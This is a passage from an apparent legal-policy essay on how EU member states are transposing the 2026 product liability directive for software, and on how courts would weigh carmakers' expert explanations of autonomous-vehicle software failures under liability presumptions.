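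The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December). It works through national laws, and until a country has passed one, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. By Reed Smith's late-summer count, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. The software developer Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had only a ministry's draft and no government bill five days before the deadline. The laws may also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that is easier to satisfy than "excessive difficulties", though the directive may not allow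 this.

Some harms fall outside the directive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability and that lawmakers were split in October over bringing such rules back. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes a debate that includes harm during testing, when a company may not yet have put anything on the market.

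Under presumptions, some manufacturers will pay for accidents that their products did not cause and pass on the cost. In a submission published by the Bundestag (2026), the German chambers of commerce objected to the disclosure provisions on grounds of procedural fairness. Presumptions also allow a court to compensate the victim without anyone learning why the car failed, which does little to prevent future crashes.

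Even with the presumptions, a court may still have to judge an explanation. A carmaker that wants to rebut a presumption will probably call an expert to testify that the software worked properly and something else caused the crash. The factfinder, who in most of Europe is a professional judge sitting without a jury, must then evaluate that testimony. A saliency map would be as weak here as in Florida, but now the carmaker loses if the judge is not persuaded.
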